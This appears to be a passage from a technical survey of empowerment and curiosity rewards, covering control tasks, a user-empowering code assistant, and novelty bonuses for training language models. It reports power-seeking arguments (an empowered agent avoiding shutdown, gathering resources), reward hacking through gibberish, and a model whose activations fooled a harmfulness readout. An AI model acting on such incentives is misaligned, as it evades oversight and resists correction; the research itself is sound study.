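An agent rewarded for empowerment learned to swing up a pendulum and keep it balanced within 3 episodes of 500 steps. The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. RMAX, an older method that also learns a model but is rewarded for the task, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states into a grid. RMAX did somewhat better in the end, as expected from a method trained on the task. Part of the difference in speed must come from the models, because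 RMAX learned about each grid cell separately, while the empowerment agent's Gaussian processes generalised between similar states.

When Jung and colleagues gave the agent a correct model instead of a learned one, maximising empowerment also kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. It made a two-link robot swing up into a handstand too, with the help of a balancing action the researchers had designed using conventional control theory. They acknowledge that these tasks suit the measure, since success means avoiding states where the agent's actions make no difference. Empowerment wouldn't make the pendulum stop at an arbitrary slanted angle that someone had chosen.

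There is less evidence from video games. *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) combined a forward model with frozen random features and used the result as a reward in Montezuma's Revenge. A DQN agent with this reward consistently left the first room, while one without it earned nothing. But the reward is the mutual information under the agent's current policy, not the capacity, so an agent that always takes the same action in some state gets no empowerment reward there, however many options it has.

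### How the reward differs from curiosity

Empowerment avoids the simplest form of the noisy-TV problem. Static provides no empowerment if the agent's actions don't affect it. A button that jumps to a random channel provides less than 1 bit, because the picture can reveal only whether the agent pressed it. A remote control with ten working channel buttons provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, even if the agent has already seen every channel. The agent may therefore still end up by the television, because it can control the picture rather than because it can't predict it. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, an empowerment-maximising agent likewise chose the responsive display over the informative inspection.

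The reward also doesn't fade. Salge and colleagues explain that motives based on learning depend on what the agent has experienced, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do from its current state, so empowerment still guides the agent when there is nothing new to learn. An estimate of empowerment changes while the networks that compute it are learning, but with an accurate model it settles at a fixed value for each state. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as combining variety and controllability, which amounts to keeping one's options open.

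However, a permanent reward gives an agent little reason to explore. Once the agent has found the best place within reach, it can stay there, as Mantiuk and colleagues' agent did when it survived but discovered nothing. In Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 rewards, the best influence and skill rewards ranked well below the best curiosity rewards. The agent may also miss opportunities beyond its horizon. For example, with a three-step horizon, a door four steps away adds nothing to its empowerment.

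### Does it amount to power-seeking?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment is seeking power almost by definition. Over five steps, this may only mean standing in the middle of a room, but over several years, money, allies and spare computers would all increase the number of futures the agent could bring about. Being switched off would be the worst possible outcome, because an agent that can't act has an empowerment of zero. The simulated bicycle stayed upright for the same reason, since the rider's actions had no effect after a fall.

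Researchers more often describe power-seeking as instrumental, meaning that an agent seeks power because it helps with some other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it can also be an intrinsic drive in universal agents such as AIXI. They study Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Their central equation can be written as

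variational empowerment = true empowerment − gap

The gap is a KL divergence between the best policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent that gets better at earning reward also comes to maximise empowerment. They add that the concern applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

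The equation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Closing the gap makes the lower bound accurate but needn't change the true empowerment. In a locked cell where every action has the same result, the true empowerment is 0. If the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0, the lower bound rises from −0.5 to its maximum of 0, but the agent still can't influence anything. Self-AIXI also eventually earns as much reward as AIXI, so it would enter the cell if the highest reward were inside. This leaves the usual instrumental explanation, that such an agent seeks power when power helps it earn reward. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power.

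Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, accept that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent. They instead train it to empower the person it works with, which they say doesn't carry this risk. This removes the direct incentive to seek power, but an assistant with more money and computing power could offer its user more options, so it might still have an instrumental reason to acquire those resources.

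### Training an assistant to empower its user

A human's empowerment is attractive as a goal because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, mention a 2017 proposal by Salge and Polani to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high. Later researchers tried similar goals, mostly in simple simulated worlds.

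Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They reason that a programmer who is writing predictable, routine code has little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Their training method has four steps:

1. Take an existing program and cut it off at a random point.
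2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the rest of the program is, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

For example, with a threshold of 80%, three tokens with a probability of 95% each would pass because their joint probability is 86%. If the next token has a probability of 50%, the joint probability falls to 43%, so the assistant learns to stop before it.

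This is a loose approximation of empowerment. It replaces the capacity with the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text, then replaces that mutual information with its upper limit, the unpredictability of the next token. Some unpredictable choices, such as the name of a variable, matter little. However, the method needs no ratings from people. In simulations where another language model stood in for the programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

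The researchers also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
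| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion. A smaller majority (61%) found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but this result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

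The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. It can't show whether they liked it because it left the important decisions to them, since an untrained assistant with equally short and infrequent suggestions might have done as well. But in the simulations, the new method beat assistants trained to write a fixed 10 or 20 tokens, which suggests that where the assistant stops matters as well as how much it writes.

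### Influence over things nobody cares about

Empowerment counts options without asking whether anyone wants them. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared it with a measure of human power that starts from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal g, the measure estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, and then combines the results:

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

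The exponent ζ is normally greater than 1, which favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, one goal the person is certain to achieve counts twice as much inside the logarithm as two goals with a 50% chance each.

In the researchers' example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can make a board of seven switches respond to the person, which blocks the way to all four goals, or freeze the switches, which opens the way. If the switches respond, the person can flip one of them or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events. If the switches are frozen, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible sequences.

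| What the assistant does | Human's empowerment | Chance of achieving the chosen goal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the switches respond | 9 bits | 0% |
| Opens the way to the goals | 3.70 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switches. Adding switches or time strengthens its preference, although the person gains nothing.

Measuring how well events reveal a person's goal doesn't solve the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of an interface with two goals, where the person achieves the one they choose 90% of the time. If someone secretly swaps the controls, trying for one goal brings about the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out which goal the person was pursuing, so the events reveal 0.9 bits about the goal with or without the swap, even though the person never succeeds after it. In reality, people might notice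 the swap and adapt, but the example rules this out.

The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the controls. Empowerment and how much events revealed about the person's goal were highest in the same state in only 57.8% of the environments. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on human power was 0.58.

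People sometimes give up options on purpose, as when they sign a lease or enrol in a course, and an assistant that maximises their options would have a reason to discourage them. Helping one person can also harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the environments tested.

A measure based on goals depends on which goals are listed, and an assistant that influences the list could raise its score by choosing goals that are easy to achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend any of the measures as a safe objective on its own, but they propose monitoring how much power the users of an AI system retain by recording how often people achieve their goals and how often they would do so by chance. They advise against training the system on that figure, because a system rewarded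 for its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

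## Curiosity rewards in training language models

Developers now teach language models much of their mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes an answer, and a program compares the final number with the solution or runs the code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0 or −1. This reward doesn't depend on anything inside the model, so the same answer earns the same reward throughout training. But it gives no credit for trying different approaches, and training on it tends to make a model's answers more alike.

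### Why checkable rewards narrow a model's answers

A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and calculates an advantage for each:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

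Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another, equally good method 1% of the time. Only about 8% of groups will contain the rarer method. In most of the other groups, training makes the common method more likely and everything else, including the rarer method, less likely. *STARE* (2026) reports that long training with algorithms like GRPO commonly leads to groups of near-identical answers, which limits how long training remains useful.

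Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 53%.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model, a version trained on worked solutions from outside, and that second model after further reinforcement learning. On 60 competition problems with up to 640 attempts each, training on the solutions raised pass@k, but reinforcement learning did not raise it further. Both kinds of training made the answers less varied, reinforcement learning much more so. Each also made some problems solvable and others unsolvable.

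Choosing different training problems may also preserve diversity, without a bonus. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy, the usual measure of variety in a model's outputs, may mean that the model has lost good solutions or that it has stopped making mistakes. An exploration bonus should preserve only the useful variety.

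### Rewarding improbable answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) began with a count bonus in *CDE*. They turned each answer into a vector and sorted the vectors into cells to count how often the model had given similar answers. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished them.

They replaced the counts with two bonuses, which they call Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE. One rewards the model for answers that it was unlikely to give. If an answer has T tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_T as it wrote them, the bonus is

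B = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

This is the average surprisal per token, which is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. Unlike ICM's reward, it measures surprise at the model's own output.

The total reward limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward:

r′ = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. The weight ω starts high, and they later remove the bonus abruptly. With ω at 1, and with rewards of 1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers, four answers might score as follows:

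| Answer | Typical token probability | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 4.6, limited to 0.33 | −0.67 |

Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised training step, unusual correct answers gain proportionally more probability than familiar ones, and confident mistakes lose proportionally more than hesitant ones. They also observed this in training. Correct answers were at first less surprising to the model than wrong ones, and this gap remained with the bonus but disappeared with ordinary GRPO, so that the GRPO model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

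### Gibberish as a noisy television

Averaged over many answers of the same length, the perplexity bonus equals the per-token entropy of the model's output. A model trained on this bonus alone would therefore learn to write random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would receive a bonus of 11.5 per token indefinitely. This is a noisy-TV problem in which the model itself produces the noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that a model can raise such novelty scores by writing incoherently.

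CDE guards against rewarding gibberish mainly by limiting the bonus. Gibberish still scores far below any correct answer, and making text more random earns no extra bonus once the typical token probability falls below about 0.72. *Count Counts* (2025), which uses a learned count bonus, also limits the bonus and ignores tokens irrelevant to the task, such as Python code in a mathematics problem where the model can't run code.

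The limit protects less well on questions that the model always gets wrong. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven have a bonus of 0.1, and the eighth is gibberish with the full 0.33. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small here, so the gibberish gets an advantage of about 2.6. Without bonuses, a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. This follows from the formulas, not an experiment. CDE's accuracy rose over its 300 training steps, so any such effect can't have been too damaging there.

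Dai and colleagues found that the perplexity bonus raised the model's average score across four mathematics benchmarks only when its weight fell during training. The model averaged 48.2% both without the bonus and with a bonus whose weight never fell. It averaged 50.6% when the weight stayed high early on and then dropped, and 48.7% and 49.7% under smoother schedules. Unlike a count bonus, the perplexity bonus doesn't reliably fade by itself, so the designer has to reduce it.

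### Disagreement about whether an answer will succeed

CDE's other bonus works with PPO, which trains a value network to predict the return from each partly written answer. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output heads and used their disagreement as the bonus, much as exploring agents use disagreement among forward models:

B = standard deviation of the heads' predictions

They add this bonus to the advantage of each token, again limiting it to a third of the advantage's size. In the versions with 8 and 16 heads, each head trained on a random half of the data.

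Unlike the perplexity bonus, this bonus shrank without a schedule. The heads' average disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on training questions than on questions from other sets. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this disagreement approaches a pseudo-count bonus as data accumulate. But the proof relies on the heads being trained on different data. In the main 4-head version, every head trained on all the data, so the theorem would imply no disagreement, yet this version did about as well as the one with 16 heads.

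All the models in the table started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The figures are the percentages of single answers that were correct:

| Training | MATH | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with perplexity bonus | 87.9 | 66.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 47.7 |
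| PPO with 4 value heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 value heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The gains are consistent but small. With 16 attempts per problem, the perplexity bonus raised GRPO's score on AIME24 from 41.9% to 48.5%, or two more problems out of 30. PPO's average hardly changed with only two value heads.

### Novelty in a frozen model's hidden states

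An answer can be improbable because its wording is odd, even if its reasoning is ordinary. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead measured novelty in the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts the next token. They average the last layer's vectors over all the tokens of an answer and compress the result at random into a shorter vector h. The novelty of a new answer is

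hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over earlier answers

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. Suppose λ is 1, each vector has two numbers, and three earlier answers had the vector (1, 0). Another answer with that vector has a novelty of 1/4, while an answer with the vector (0, 1) has a novelty of 1.

Tuyls and colleagues first used this without any training. A fixed model wrote thousands of answers to a question, and their method, RepExp, repeatedly picked the answer most unlike those already picked. A checker then tested the picks in order. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, RepExp made checking over 50% more efficient than random picking on four of the five tasks. It helped most on hard questions and with strong models, and sometimes did worse than random picking with weak ones. The model still had to write all the answers, so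 the method is useful mainly where checking takes a lot of time or money. In a test on proteins, RepExp found a plausible sequence after an average of 6.7 checks, compared with 240 for random picking, though the checker was a predictive model rather than a laboratory experiment.

This setting also provided some direct evidence of a noisy-TV problem. When Tuyls and colleagues made the model's word choices much more random, RepExp no longer beat random selection. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states but are no more likely to be correct. As with random network distillation, noise can still look new even when the network is frozen.

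For training, they added the novelty score to GRPO's reward:

r′ = r + 0.01 × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

The hidden states came from a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change how the bonus represented a given answer. The extra pass through this copy made each step take about 37% longer. The method used a new random compression at each step and built Σ only from the current group of eight answers. An answer therefore earned the bonus for differing from the other seven, even if the model had written many like it earlier in training.

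The novelty score is always below 1 here, so the bonus never reaches 0.01 and can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. But when every answer in a group gets the same ordinary reward, GRPO's division magnifies even a tiny bonus. This encourages different ways of being right when all eight answers are correct, but unusual mistakes when all eight are wrong. Tuyls and colleagues found that giving the bonus to groups with no correct answer made performance worse, so they omitted it for those groups. This result supports the concern about gibberish in CDE.

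The bonus prevented the usual loss at large k. On AIME 2024, the model trained with RepExp solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. Its answers were less probable under the original model, whereas GRPO's were the same or more probable. However, scores at small k were slightly lower, and a simpler method that favours improbable correct answers did a little better on AIME until k reached 64. The researchers also used the same 30 AIME problems to choose which version of each model to test, so the AIME comparison is not fully independent.

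### What language-model agents lack

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, November 2026) argues that none of this should count as curiosity. The paper's main point is that a language model in use is a fixed function from its context, the text it has been given so far, to the next token. Sampling more randomly, searching over many answers or retrieving documents changes what goes into the function or how the agent uses its output. None of these improves a model of the agent's surroundings, whereas the forward model in ICM improves while the agent plays.

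They would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. The predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve the predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the context.

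An agent doing open-ended research would also have to choose what to investigate. Suppose it is studying a new material. An agent that merely samples proposes varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then runs the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses.

Amayuelas and colleagues criticise CDE's perplexity bonus for measuring the model's own output instead of the environment's responses. This criticism applies less to the value heads, which predict whether an external checker will accept an answer and disagree less with each other as they learn. But the value heads are used only during training, so a deployed agent wouldn't use them to choose its actions.

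Language models do learn from their context. The researchers accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that such agents don't choose actions in order to learn and that they lose the improvement when the context runs out. They give WorldLLM as an example of a system that meets all four conditions without changing the language model's weights. WorldLLM keeps a list of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and seeks observations that the hypotheses predict badly.

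The paper proposes tests that could show whether an agent meets the conditions. One checks whether the agent's predictions stay accurate when its context is cleared but its stored memory is kept, and get worse when both are erased. Another offers the agent actions of equal value to the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. The paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that agents meeting the conditions would do better work.

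### Concept readouts as training rewards

Other researchers have used internal activations to reward the content of an answer instead of its novelty. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy model for science answers that met written criteria. The judge was a simple classifier applied to the hidden states of a separate, frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy's score on the criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge more than four times as large, which generated its verdicts as text, took 10.7 times as long and produced a policy that scored 0.594.

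In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fitted readouts for harmfulness and dishonesty to a model's activations, then trained the same model to lower them. They used the readouts as a loss rather than a reinforcement learning reward, so they could calculate directly how to change the activations. This probably makes a readout easier to fool than a reward that only scores finished answers.

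With a fixed readout, the loss fell to zero but the model still gave harmful answers, because its activations had moved to the side of the boundary that the readout classified as harmless. When the researchers updated the readout after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment, updated readouts raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. In the harmfulness results, however, one model answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish, and many other answers were broken text.

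Prasad and colleagues rewarded a model for correcting false claims and avoided this problem by applying their readouts to the activations of a frozen copy. After training, the readouts picked out good corrections just as well from the trained model's own activations. Reinforcement learning against the frozen copy had apparently not changed the relevant activations enough to affect the readouts.

### A bonus should fade and a concept should not

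A concept reward and a curiosity bonus are both numbers computed from a network's internal state, and the policy learns to raise them. Either can therefore rise without the intended behaviour. For example, gibberish can earn a novelty bonus, and a harmful answer can produce activations that a readout classifies as harmless.

A novelty bonus should fall as a kind of answer becomes familiar, but an honesty reward should be as high for the hundredth honest answer as for the first. If the honesty reward falls when the answers are equally honest, the readout no longer measures honesty.

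Mistakes in the two rewards also have different consequences. When Dai and colleagues removed the perplexity bonus, the checker still rewarded correct answers, so training could undo some of the bonus's bad effects. Designers usually use a concept readout because they have no checker that is easy to run. If the readout drifts, training continues towards the wrong goal, and the error can't be detected from the reward alone.

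Curiosity predictors and concept readouts also need different data for updates. A curiosity predictor can train on whatever the policy encounters, since it is meant to track what has become familiar. A concept readout needs examples whose labels don't come from the readout itself. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers kept the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, with the same labels, and passed them through the changing model to get new activations each time they updated the readout.
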